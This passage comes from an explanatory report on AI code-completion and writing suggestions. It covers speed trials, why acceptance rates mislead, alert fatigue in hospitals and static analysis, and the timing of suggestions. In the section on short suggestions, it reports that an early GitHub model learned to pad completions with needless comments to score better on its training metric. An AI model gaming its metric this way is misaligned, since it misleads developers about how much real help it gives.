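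No group with AI completed significantly more tasks than the group without it, perhaps because 35 minutes was too short for the time savings to add up. The benefit also seemed to depend on the type of task. People with AI were 26% faster at rearranging data and 17% faster at editing existing code, but 11% slower at algorithmic puzzles. Those puzzles resemble the tests that developers use to rank coding models, so a model that scores well on such tests won't necessarily save programmers time on similar problems.

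### Newer studies of completion

Recent studies seldom compare completion with no assistance, because most coding assistants now also include chat and agents (programs that carry out several steps by themselves). As an exception, *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025) tested 22 employees at the software company SAP on short Java and office tasks, with and without Copilot. When they had Copilot, they could use its inline suggestions, chat, both or neither.

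Tasks on which people used only inline suggestions took about 37% less time than tasks without Copilot, according to the study's statistical model. People who used both suggestions and chat saved no significant amount of time. This isn't necessarily a reason to avoid combining them, since people may have turned to chat because the suggestions weren't working. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues think that switching between the two often meant the first choice had been unsatisfactory.

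Another comparison didn't depend on these choices. Half the participants worked without Copilot in the first session, while the other half had it in both. The researchers found no significant difference in time between the groups. With so few people, they could easily have missed a real benefit, but the result is a reason to treat the 37% as a correlation.

*From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026) tests a narrower question on a much larger scale. It compares ordinary code completion, which guesses every detail even when the model is unsure, with a version that leaves a marked gap for the programmer to fill in. In an online comparison covering 1.8 million interactions, the new version reduced checking time and typing effort by 31–37%. Both groups received suggestions, so the test doesn't show how much time either version saves compared with no suggestions. It does show that how much work a suggestion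 creates depends partly on what the tool does when the model is unsure. A wrong variable name is more work than a blank, because the programmer has to find it before she can replace it.

Based on all the trials, a time saving of about a fifth on suitable tasks is a better guess than a saving of more than half. Most of the trials used models that are now at least two years old. Better models should make more suggestions worth accepting, but users will still need to read the suggestions.

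### Chat and agents

Some of the best-known findings about AI and programming speed concern chatbots and agents, which programmers use when they have decided they want help. These findings can't show whether programmers benefit from suggestions they didn't request.

*The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025) reports that students modifying existing code took 35% less time with Copilot, but they used a mixture of chat and inline tools. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) studied 16,223 engineers at Microsoft over 43 weeks. For the same amount of coding time, engineers completed an estimated 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks when they didn't use it. This comparison accounts for differences between engineers and for busy weeks, but engineers may use Copilot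 most when their work happens to suit it.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. They were slower with AI tools, yet afterwards they estimated that the tools had reduced their time by 20%. By contrast, programmers in the trial by Peng and colleagues estimated a gain of 35%, well below the measured one.

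### Why people keep suggestions that slow them down

People who misjudge their speed this badly may not notice that suggestions are slowing them down. They tend to remember a long word that appeared after three letters better than a second lost here and there. But people also have good reasons to accept a slower keyboard.

One is effort. In Quinn and Zhai's experiment, people preferred the keyboard that required fewer keystrokes, even though it took them longer. The SAP employees also reported a lower workload when they used only inline suggestions than when they worked without Copilot. On normal working days, however, they rated tasks where they used AI as more mentally demanding but also more productive. They could use any AI tool on those days, so the extra demand may have come from chat or switching between tools.

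Another reason is spelling. Lehmann and colleagues identified eight ways people use suggestions, including completing and correcting words. Some people deliberately leave out capitals or apostrophes and pick the suggestion that contains them. In Li and Feit's simulation, a keyboard that offered capitalised words more readily encouraged this habit and reduced typing speed from 35 to 32 words a minute. Someone unsure how to spell "accommodate" may still be glad to spend an extra second checking the suggestion bar.

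Suggestions can also help people decide what to write. Most typing experiments don't measure this because participants copy text and already know the next word. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people compose four short e-mails each, with a different number of suggestions for each e-mail. The suggestions were up to four words long and came from GPT-2, an early language model.

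| Suggestions shown at once | Time per e-mail | Time to choose a suggestion | Words taken from suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 196 s | – | – |
| One | 188 s | 2.4 s | 15 |
| Three | 209 s | 4.0 s | 22 |
| Six | 247 s | 5.5 s | 20 |

The e-mails averaged 46 words, so people took a third or more of their text from the suggestions without finishing noticeably sooner. Only the delay with six suggestions was statistically significant. When asked what they liked, 22% of people mentioned inspiration and 15% mentioned efficiency. Three suggestions were the most popular choice, with 62% calling that number "just right", though one suggestion was quicker.

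### Help in a second language

Nearly 60% of the participants in that experiment weren't native speakers of English. They took an average of 21 words per e-mail from the suggestions, compared with 14 for native speakers. Showing more suggestions at once also increased their use of suggestions more than it did for native speakers. This makes sense, because recognising a natural phrase in a foreign language is often easier than producing one.

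Buschek and colleagues found good evidence that second-language writers use suggestions more than native speakers do, but only weak evidence that suggestions save them time. With one suggestion, second-language writers' average time fell from 234 to 215 seconds, while native speakers' rose from 140 to 148 seconds. This fits the idea that suggestions help most when writing is slow, but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

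### Who gains and who loses

People with motor impairments probably have the most to gain from suggestions, because each keystroke may take them much longer. Word suggestions originated in communication aids for people with disabilities. If someone needs two seconds to select each letter or suggestion, replacing three letters with one suggestion saves four seconds, minus the time spent reading the list. Fewer keystrokes also help someone who finds each movement tiring or painful, even if the sentence takes just as long to write.

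Predictions don't guarantee faster communication, however. According to Li and Feit, simulations by Koester and Levine in the 1990s showed that the benefit depended heavily on how accurate the predictions were, how the list was organised and how long users took to decide. Li and Feit's own model can't settle the question because it is based on 27 people, mostly young adults, and the researchers say they need more data to simulate people with tremors.

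Among people without such impairments, fast typists have the least to gain, especially on a full keyboard. Slow phone typists could save more time, but Lehmann and colleagues found that suggestions slowed them down too. For them, the main reasons to offer word suggestions are better spelling and less effort.

It is less clear how the benefit varies with experience among programmers. In the early Copilot trial, less experienced programmers seemed to gain more, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. MIT Sloan reports the same pattern from the three company experiments, where less experienced developers were also more likely to adopt the tool. At Google, Paradis and colleagues saw signs that senior engineers gained more, but the difference was far from significant.

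The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. A beginner can run a small web server and see whether it works, but checking a change to Google's internal systems requires knowledge a junior engineer may not have. Suggestions probably help most when code is tedious to write and easy to check. They are likely to slow programmers down when the hard part is deciding what to write, because programmers still have to solve the problem while also reading the assistant's attempts.

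## What does an acceptance rate tell us?

The acceptance rate is the share of shown suggestions that users accept. Companies track it because they can collect it through telemetry, whereas timing people with and without an assistant requires an experiment. GitHub includes it in the dashboard for Copilot's business customers. LeadDev's *The rise* (2025) calls it the de facto measure of coding assistants, though one that may be falling out of use. The rate works fairly well for comparing two similar versions of one product, but it is a poor guide to which product is better, and a company that tries to maximise it may end up with less useful suggestions.

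### Why companies chose it

GitHub wanted a usage figure that matched how productive programmers felt. According to GitHub's *Research* (2022), the acceptance rate matched best of those it tried. In the full study, *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) compared 2,047 survey responses with four weeks of usage data. In the survey, Copilot users rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot".

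The correlation between the acceptance rate and the overall survey score was only 0.24, so the rate accounts for about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt. The direction of causation is also unclear, since programmers who like Copilot may be more willing to accept its suggestions. And people can be wrong about their productivity, as the developers in METR's trial were. Ziegler and colleagues point out that a programmer whose faulty Tab key accepted 80% of suggestions by accident would probably be no more productive.

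### Accepted out of how many?

In those four weeks, the average user reached 13,085 points where a suggestion might have been appropriate. Copilot showed 1,872 suggestions, and the user accepted 504, which is 27% of the suggestions shown and 4% of the opportunities.

Many suggestions never reach the screen. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that JetBrains, a maker of code editors, shows 31% of the completions its models generate. Users accept 31% of the completions shown, so the acceptance rate is about 10% as a share of everything generated.

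Other suggestions disappear before anyone can read them, because the programmer keeps typing. Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* and *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), which covers Meta's assistant CodeCompose, both give rates only for suggestions that stayed visible for about three-quarters of a second or more. This makes sense for learning what people thought of the suggestions they saw, but it raises the rate. If users accept 200 of 1,000 suggestions, the rate is 20%. If 200 of the rejected suggestions vanished too quickly to count, the rate becomes 25%.

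How long a suggestion stays visible also affects how often people accept it. Google's Smart Paste suggests corrections to code that a developer has just pasted, and at first the suggestion disappeared as soon as the developer scrolled or moved the cursor. Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues (2025) report in *Smart Paste* that keeping the suggestion visible for at least two seconds raised the acceptance rate by 30.4%.

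The definition of acceptance matters just as much. Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, logged how 55 students handled single-line suggestions in a programming exercise. The average student accepted 18 suggestions without changing them, pressed Tab on another 18 but immediately edited or deleted them, and ignored 36. Hutchison and colleagues count only the unchanged suggestions as accepted, which gives a rate of about 25%. Counting every press of Tab, as JetBrains does, gives nearly 50%.

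### Which published rates can we compare?

The rates below come from the studies above and three others. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) covers an assistant for Ansible, a language for automating IT systems. *Mellum* (2025) covers JetBrains' cloud-based completion. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) covers a coding assistant whose developers later changed the timing of its suggestions.

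| Tool | Year | Suggestions counted | Acceptance rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2022 | All shown | 27% | Ziegler and colleagues |
| Google, single-line completion | 2022 | Visible for over 0.75 s | 25% | Google Research |
| Meta CodeCompose | 2023 | Visible for at least 0.75 s | 22% | *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* |
| Ansible Lightspeed | 2023–24 | All those received by returning users | 66% | Sahoo and colleagues |
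| JetBrains, cloud completion | 2025 | All shown | 30–38%, depending on language | *Mellum* |
| Google Smart Paste | 2025 | Corrections to pasted code | 45% | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Assistant with no added delay | 2025 | All suggestions | 5% | *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* |

Google's 25% and Meta's 22% are probably the easiest rates to compare, since both companies measured their own engineers at about the same time and used the same minimum display time. JetBrains and GitHub use similar definitions, but their figures are three years apart. Ansible Lightspeed has a large advantage because its suggestions appear after the user has typed a description of the task and pressed Enter, which is close to asking for a suggestion. Smart Paste also has an advantage because it makes suggestions when developers paste code, and Google's developers edit 72% of the code they paste.

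*AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) reports a later acceptance rate of 37% for Google's code completion. The suggestions had probably improved, but a shift towards longer suggestions could also explain part of the increase, since multi-line suggestions already had a rate of 34% in the earlier data.

*NES* (2025), a paper on a tool that suggests the next edit, warns that comparing acceptance rates directly is misleading, then tries to correct for the differences. It multiplies the tool's rate by 1.84, the average number of lines per acceptance, to get 43% for edits, which implies an original rate of about 24%. The adjusted figure isn't a share of anything. By the same calculation, a tool whose users accepted 55% of its suggestions would have a rate above 100%.

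Typing studies often count words instead. In Li and Feit's phone data, people picked a suggestion for about a third of the words where they looked at the suggestions. This is similar to the rates for code, but ordinary telemetry doesn't record where people look.

Acceptance rates also depend on who uses the tool. Among Copilot's American users, Ziegler and colleagues found a rate of 21.2% during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. The difference came mainly from who was programming, since people who usually worked on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions when they worked at a weekend. A product could therefore raise its rate without improving, by attracting more weekend programmers.

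### A higher rate can mean less help

The simplest way to raise the rate is to show fewer suggestions. *When to Show a Suggestion?* uses past Copilot data to estimate the effect of a filter. At one setting, it would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, and users had rejected 91.3% of those. By these figures, the acceptance rate would have risen from 22.5% to about 38%. (The researchers calculate 45.6%, but expect that to be too high.) The filter would also have hidden about a fifth of the suggestions that users had accepted. Whether that loss is worth it depends on how much time the rejected suggestions wasted.

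When JetBrains tested filters on real users, acceptance rates rose by 33–48%, depending on the programming language, according to de Moor and colleagues. The share of code that came from completion fell by an estimated 10–14%. This fall was not statistically significant, but the groups were small. Cursor, another maker of code editors, reports a 28% higher acceptance rate for a model that makes 21% fewer suggestions. Both figures are needed to see that this is a clear improvement, because together they imply that users would accept about as many suggestions as before (1.28 × 0.79 ≈ 1.01) while seeing about a fifth fewer.

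The rate can also be lower for a tool that contributes more. For Go code, JetBrains' small local model had an acceptance rate of 42%, compared with 38% for its larger cloud model. Yet completion supplied 37% of the code with the local model and 46% with the cloud model. Different people may have used the two models, which could explain some of the difference.

The share of code that an assistant supplies is also hard to compare between companies. CodeCompose supplied 8% of the code that Meta's engineers typed, but that figure leaves out large pastes. Nguyen and colleagues report that Google's developers paste code four times as often as they type it, so how a company counts pasted code could change the result considerably.

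### Different reactions behind the same keystroke

A programmer may reject a suggestion because it is bad or because she didn't want one at that moment. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (2024) distinguishes these two reasons and adds that they often overlap. Someone who has just switched from writing code to reading documentation will probably ignore even a perfect suggestion.

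It is much easier to predict whether a programmer will accept a suggestion if you know what she is doing. *When to Show a Suggestion?* tests this with 1,096 suggestions from the 21 programmers who had labelled their own activities. A model that used only telemetry predicted their decisions with 62% accuracy, and adding the labels raised this to 84%. Acceptance therefore depends a lot on when a suggestion appears, as well as on the suggestion itself.

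Programmers also benefit from some suggestions without pressing Tab. They may only need a reminder of a function's name. In Hutchison and colleagues' study, 34 of the 55 students typed out at least one suggestion by hand. The researchers counted this as acceptance, but a log of Tab presses would not include it.

Acceptance is equally ambiguous. Users of Ansible Lightspeed deleted 18% of the suggestions they had accepted. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that grey text may be hard to review, so some people accept a suggestion to read it properly. Others accept without checking. When researchers planted wrong suggestions, the students who pressed Tab most often also tended to accept more of them.

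Acceptance rates also change as people's habits change. The rate for Smart Paste rose over time even though the model stayed the same. Nguyen and colleagues observed that developers had begun to accept imperfect suggestions and fix them, because this was quicker than fixing the original paste. Editing after acceptance rose along with the rate.

### Why short suggestions score well

Suppose an assistant has written a seven-line function, and each line has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The whole function then has a 48% chance of being right. If programmers accept only correct code, a system that maximises its acceptance rate will offer just the first line. That supplies 0.9 lines on average, whereas offering the whole function would supply 3.3. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2022 that splitting suggestions in half would probably raise the acceptance rate, because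 one acceptance would become two.

*When to Show a Suggestion?* reports an experiment on this problem. The researchers used Copilot telemetry to train a model that predicts whether a programmer will accept a suggestion, given the code so far. They took correct solutions to the 164 Python problems in HumanEval, a standard test for coding models, and cut each one off after every token (a word or a fragment of one) to make candidate suggestions. For the solution `return np.mean(x)`, the candidates range from `return` to the full line. The model scored every candidate, and the researchers recorded the length of the highest-rated one. Ideally, the model would have rated the complete solution highest.

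When the prompt contained only a description of the problem, the lengths of the model's top choices were spread almost evenly from very short to complete. When the prompt also contained one to three lines of the solution, the top choice ended within the first fifth of the solution for over 60 problems, compared with about 33 if the lengths had been spread evenly. For at least 40 problems, the top choice was just the first token.

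The researchers caution that the model may have favoured short suggestions partly because it had learned only from reactions to Copilot's suggestions, which tended to be short. They add that the numerical representation of the code may also have introduced a bias. No programmer saw the chosen suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much such a ranking would slow people down.

GitHub later described a similar problem with Copilot. According to *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also optimises for accepted-and-retained characters, which measures how much accepted text users keep. GitHub reports that its new model increased this figure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. The new target may have helped, but the model also had 35% lower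 latency, which could have made people more willing to accept its suggestions.

During training, an early version of GitHub's model learned to write longer completions padded with comments, and GitHub had to penalise unnecessary comments. This is a reason to doubt the claim in Devin's *The Golden Metrics* that nobody can game "characters per opportunity", which divides the amount of accepted text by the number of times the tool could have made a suggestion. The measure removes the incentive to hide or shorten suggestions, but a useful line with three needless comments still scores better than the line alone. Devin also competes with GitHub's Copilot, which it criticises for relying on acceptance rates.

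### What retained text still misses

Measuring retained text at least shows when people accept a suggestion and then delete it. The result depends on how long the company waits before checking and how much editing it allows. Ziegler and colleagues tracked accepted suggestions for ten minutes and counted a suggestion as mostly unchanged if users had altered less than about a third of it.

| Time since acceptance | Unchanged | Mostly unchanged |
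|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 64% | 86% |
| 2 minutes | 56% | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 51% | 77% |
| 10 minutes | 46% | 76% |

Google finds that 54% of characters from ordinary completion are still there after 30 minutes. Sahoo and colleagues use a stricter definition of acceptance, which excludes suggestions that users later delete, edit by half or more, or change in a critical part. This lowers the acceptance rate for Ansible Lightspeed from 66% to 49%.

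The share of accepted suggestions still in place after ten minutes barely correlated with how productive Copilot users felt. Ziegler and colleagues think a rough draft to tinker with may help as much as a correct but obvious line. If so, a programmer who rewrites most of a suggestion may still have benefited from it.

The more serious problem is that text also survives when nobody notices it is wrong. A line that mishandles leap years can stay in a program for years, and it counts as a success at every check until someone finds the bug. Waiting longer before checking helps only a little because, as Ziegler and colleagues point out, a suggestion eventually becomes part of the code, and later changes may have nothing to do with its quality. Finding such errors requires testing the code or tracing bugs back to the suggestions that introduced them.

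Retained text is even less informative for writing that people finish and send, because a wrong autocorrection that the writer misses stays in the letter permanently.

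## Why do people start dismissing suggestions, and does better timing help?

Users of most assistants reject more suggestions than they accept. Some read a suggestion and decide they don't want it. Others distrust the tool and discount whatever it offers. Still others have override fatigue and dismiss suggestions without reading them.

Rejecting suggestions after reading them, no longer looking at them, and distrusting the assistant can look identical in usage data, but they need different remedies. Better suggestions should win over a programmer who has been reading them and turning them down, but they may do nothing for one who has stopped looking, because she won't notice the improvement. Someone who distrusts an assistant may be right to, in which case the company should fix the assistant before trying to win her trust.

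Better timing seems to help. Waiting until people stop typing is the simplest method and has the best support. The evidence for cleverer methods comes from small studies, most of which changed something else along with the timing.

### Why a checker looks worse to a better writer

Suppose a grammar checker catches 80% of faulty sentences and wrongly flags 4% of sound ones. Two writers each run it on 1,000 sentences.

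| | Weaker writer | Stronger writer |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sentences | 50 | 10 |
| Faulty sentences flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Sound sentences flagged | 38 | about 40 |
| All flags | 78 | about 48 |
| Share of flags that are right | 51% | 17% |

The checker is equally good in both columns. It seems worse to the stronger writer because she makes fewer mistakes for it to find, while the number of sound sentences it can wrongly flag hardly changes. To give her the same 51%, the developers would have to cut wrong flags from 4% of sound sentences to about 0.8%.

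The same thing happens to one writer within a single document. Once the weaker writer has fixed the 40 faulty sentences that the checker found, the only underlines left when she comes back the next day are the 38 false alarms. The ten errors that the checker missed are not underlined. A few weeks of this could lead anyone to ignore underlines, which is a good reason for a checker to keep track of what a writer has already dismissed.

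Ignoring the flags might be sensible. In the earlier coding example, a suggestion was worth showing only if it had at least a 25% chance of being accepted. If the same threshold applied here, the stronger writer would do better to ignore all 48 flags. An observer would probably call that fatigue, even though the odds could justify it. But a flagged sentence is still about 17 times as likely to be faulty as her average sentence, so in a job application, where one mistake may matter a lot, she should probably check every flag.

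### Drug alerts in hospitals

Much of the research on alert fatigue comes from hospitals, where software warns clinicians about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses as they prescribe. Clinicians override most of these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates between 46% and 96%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and reports an average override rate of 79.8% for drug-interaction alerts.

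Many of the overrides in those figures are justified. A doctor may override an allergy alert because the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* gives duplicate messages, known exceptions and bad timing as other reasons, and warns against equating overrides with fatigue or unsafe care.

Researchers separate justified overrides from missed dangers by having pharmacists or doctors check a sample of overrides against patients' records and clinical guidelines. Nanji and colleagues did this for several types of outpatient alert, in a study included in the review by Poly and colleagues. The last column of this table combines the two before it to estimate how often clinicians overrode an alert they should have heeded.

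| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Drug not on the preferred list | 85% | 57% | 37% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts. We can therefore learn very little about safety from the override rate alone.

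It doesn't say much about fatigue either. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, use the same study to explain why. Override rates ranged from 29% to 85% depending on the type of alert, whereas clinicians who were tired of alerts in general would presumably override every type at a similar rate. Ray and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have underestimated the danger of drug interactions, perhaps because of how the software presented them. If so, showing fewer interaction alerts could remove some that clinicians needed, and making the severity clearer would be better. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, since a clinician can recognise a type of alert at a glance and be tired of that type in particular.

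Few researchers have tried to measure fatigue directly. Ray and colleagues looked at 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Only three covered whether overrides were appropriate. They propose instead measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after accounting for other causes such as a heavier workload. This measure still needs testing.

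Some evidence fits the idea that people dismiss more alerts after seeing many of them. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers three years of alerts about drugs and kidney function. The 40 prescribers who each triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with 70% for everyone else. But these prescribers may also treat many kidney patients and have good reasons to override the alerts. A review of 289 overrides offers only limited support for that explanation, because just 29% were appropriate, and the prescribers who overrode the most alerts did slightly worse than the rest.

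Fatigue may also take more than one form. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish cognitive overload, when people have too much work and too many alerts, from desensitisation, when they have seen the same alert too often. A quiet day should ease overload but probably not desensitisation. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, repeated false alarms can lead clinicians to override alerts automatically and miss the ones that could prevent harm.

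Distrust can look like fatigue from outside but feel quite different. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, one participant said the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A clinician like this would override a very high share of alerts from the first day, so Ray and colleagues' measure would detect no decline.

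Five of the studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues looked at patient outcomes, and all five linked inappropriate overrides to more harm from drugs.

### Google's limit on false alarms

Programmers get similar warnings from static analysis, software that looks for likely bugs without running the code. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers at Google kept their colleagues from ignoring these warnings. They count a warning as an "effective false positive" if a developer saw it and took no positive action, even if the warning was technically correct. No more than 10% of the warnings shown during code review may be effective false positives. Developers can click "Not useful" on a warning, and if an analysis gets too many of these clicks, the engineers switch it off until its makers improve it.

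This standard is hard to meet. For 90% of its flags to be right, the grammar checker in the example could wrongly flag at most about one in 200 of the weaker writer's correct sentences and one in 1,100 of the stronger writer's.

An advantage of Google's definition is that nobody has to work out why a developer ignored a warning. It works well if developers are usually good judges of what matters, which seems reasonable for most of the problems that colleagues discuss in code review. It could be dangerous in a hospital, because every type of alert in the table above would fail the 10% limit, including the kidney alerts that clinicians should have heeded. The same danger exists in programming when a warning is about a security hole that the developer doesn't understand.

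### Can grey text tire people out?

Ghost text falls far short of Google's standard. Copilot users in 2022 rejected 73% of the suggestions they saw, yet many were happy with the product. They could tolerate so many misses because they only had to keep typing to dismiss a suggestion, whereas a clinician often has to close a window and give a reason before continuing.

Missing a good suggestion usually matters less too. A programmer who overlooks a correct completion has to write the line herself, which takes a few seconds, so fatigue with code completion mostly means losing the time it would have saved. Fatigue with spelling and grammar checkers can do more harm, because a writer who no longer notices the red lines will leave in mistakes that the program found.

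The false-alarm arithmetic applies to any tool that looks for rare problems, even when the stakes are low. It matters a great deal for an assistant that interrupts to point out possible bugs, because a careful programmer's code may contain few. Ordinary code completion is less affected, since programmers need a next line far more often than good writers need a correction.

Ray and colleagues' proposed measure could also work for writing tools. It would be easier to apply there than in a hospital, because "teh" is obviously a mistake, while judging a hospital alert takes a panel of pharmacists. If a writer corrected nearly every underlined "teh" in her first month but leaves a third of them in her sixth, she has probably stopped looking. If she still corrects "teh" but ignores the underline beneath the surname "Thier", she is reading the flags and choosing which to act on.

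### Waiting for a pause

The easiest way to avoid interrupting someone is to wait until she stops typing. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* describes a trial of this approach at a research centre, where nine programmers used a coding assistant regularly over two months. At first the assistant made a suggestion after every keystroke. The researchers then used a fixed delay of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, depending on the day, and finally a delay that adapted to the programmer.

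| Phase | Suggestions | Accepted | Dismissed within 0.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5,460 | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Fixed delay | 1,225 | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| Adaptive delay | 1,032 | 18.6% | 0.3% |

The researchers call dismissals within 0.3 seconds "blind rejections", because nobody could have read the suggestion in that time. Most probably came from people who were already pressing the next key, so they don't prove fatigue. They also explain little of the improvement, since leaving them out of the first phase would raise its acceptance rate only from 4.9% to 5.3%. Most of the suggestions that programmers didn't accept stayed on the screen for longer than 0.3 seconds.

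Programmers may have accepted a larger share of suggestions because the assistant stopped guessing from half-typed words. If so, a short delay removes bad suggestions without making anyone more receptive. The delay is still worthwhile, because programmers had far fewer suggestions to deal with for each one they accepted. But the phases ran in sequence without random assignment, and most participants had never used an AI plug-in for their editor before, so some of the increase may have come from practice.

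The adaptive delay depended partly on the programmer's task. Once a minute, a language model classified her as writing new code or debugging. The delay could range from 0.8 to 1.4 seconds for writing and from 1.0 to 1.6 seconds for debugging. Within that range, it became shorter if she had accepted many suggestions in the past minute and longer if she had accepted few. It changed by at most 0.1 seconds at a time so that she wouldn't notice a jump.

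It isn't clear that the adaptive delay worked better than the fixed one. The increase in the acceptance rate from 15.4% to 18.6% was only just statistically significant, and the test treated every suggestion as independent even though they all came from nine people. In one adaptive-delay session plotted in the paper, a programmer accepted 74 of 266 suggestions. If the total for the adaptive phase includes that session, it could account for the whole difference, because the acceptance rate across the other sessions in that phase was 15.4%, the same as with the fixed delay.

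### Predicting a bad moment from typing

The same researchers also tried cancelling suggestions instead of delaying them. In *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) trained a small model to predict, before the assistant wrote a suggestion, whether the programmer would accept it. The model used signals such as typing speed, pauses, undo commands, errors and recent acceptances, but not the code itself. It blocked the request if the predicted chance of acceptance was 10% or less. Programmers were less likely to accept suggestions when they typed fast and steadily or often used the editor's help and automatic fixes, and more likely to when they typed more slowly with more interruptions.

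On past data, the filter would have blocked 42% of the suggestions that programmers rejected and only 3.5% of those they accepted. After the researchers switched it on, it blocked 35% of requests, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%.

The filter can't have produced all of that increase just by removing bad suggestions. At the old rate of 18.4%, programmers would have accepted suggestions from about 403 of the 2,190 requests made after the change, but they accepted 486. The filter blocked 768 requests, and even if it had blocked none of those 403, the acceptance rate would have risen only to 28%.

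This study was another before-and-after comparison of nine regular users, recruited in the same way as for the study of delays, with no control group, so it can't show what caused the rise. The programmers may have started paying more attention because the assistant was wasting less of it, which would be good evidence that override fatigue exists in coding and that a filter can reverse it. They may also have been doing different work or have grown used to the tool. Switching the filter on and off at random, for a day at a time, would show how much of the rise the filter caused.

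### After a commit or in the middle of a task

A pause in typing is ambiguous, because the programmer may have finished a thought or be stuck in a difficult one. An assistant can instead wait for an event that marks the end of a piece of work, such as a commit, when the programmer saves a finished set of changes to the project's history.

*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 professional developers. For five days of their normal work, they used a JetBrains code editor with an experimental assistant that offered to help improve the quality of their code. An earlier prototype made offers only while people were asking for or considering AI edits. The seven JetBrains developers who tried it recommended also making offers later, such as after a commit, and one said he preferred to write code first and optimise it afterwards. They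 also found it intrusive when the chat panel opened by itself, so the final version showed a small notice and let developers decide whether to open the panel.

The assistant made 229 offers at three kinds of moment:

| Moment | What the assistant offered | Offers | Developer opened the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a commit | A review of the changes | 155 | 52% |
| After an ambiguous request to the AI | Guidance and improvements | 35 | 46% |
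| After the developer declined an AI edit | An explanation or another approach | 39 | 31% |

Developers actively dismissed 62% of the offers that followed a declined edit, compared with 23% of those that followed an ambiguous request. One developer said the offers after declined edits felt "like advertisement".

Kuo and colleagues conclude that timing is crucial, citing earlier research in which people's mental workload fell at the boundaries between tasks. Their data fit that explanation, but the assistant offered something different at each moment. After a commit, it offered a review, which many developers want anyway. After a developer declined the AI's edit, it offered more help from the same AI. The developer may have dismissed that offer because she had good reason to expect another poor answer, which would be distrust or a reasoned rejection. To isolate the effect of timing, the researchers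 would have needed to offer the same review at randomly chosen moments.

The samples are also small, so the gap between 52% and 46% could easily be chance. The gap between 52% and 31% is harder to attribute to chance, although many of the offers went to the same few people. Opening an offer only means that the developer wanted to see it, so these percentages aren't comparable with acceptance rates for code completion, where the user sees the code before accepting it.

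Engagement stayed steady over the five days, but people may still have tired of the offers. The number of machines in active use fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth. If the people who found the offers annoying stopped using the assistant, the engagement rate among those who remained could have stayed the same. Only 27% of the 15 developers who completed the final survey considered the suggestions reliable, so distrust probably explains some of the dismissals too.

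The study's other main result is that developers took an average of 45.4 seconds to respond to code that came from an unrequested offer, compared with 101.4 seconds when they had asked for help. Kuo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that well-timed suggestions are easier to understand.

The difference in time has other possible explanations. Example snippets made up 42% of requested help but only 15% of unrequested help. A developer has to adapt a snippet to her own code, whereas the editor could insert most of the unrequested suggestions directly and highlight what had changed. The measured times also cover only code that someone accepted or copied, not code that people read and rejected. The researchers used a statistical test designed for matched pairs on sessions they drew at random from each group, so its result is hard to interpret. And people may have spent less time on the unrequested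 code because they checked it less carefully. Without knowing how many mistakes they missed, we can't tell whether 45 seconds was better than 101.

### Faster reading, more disruption

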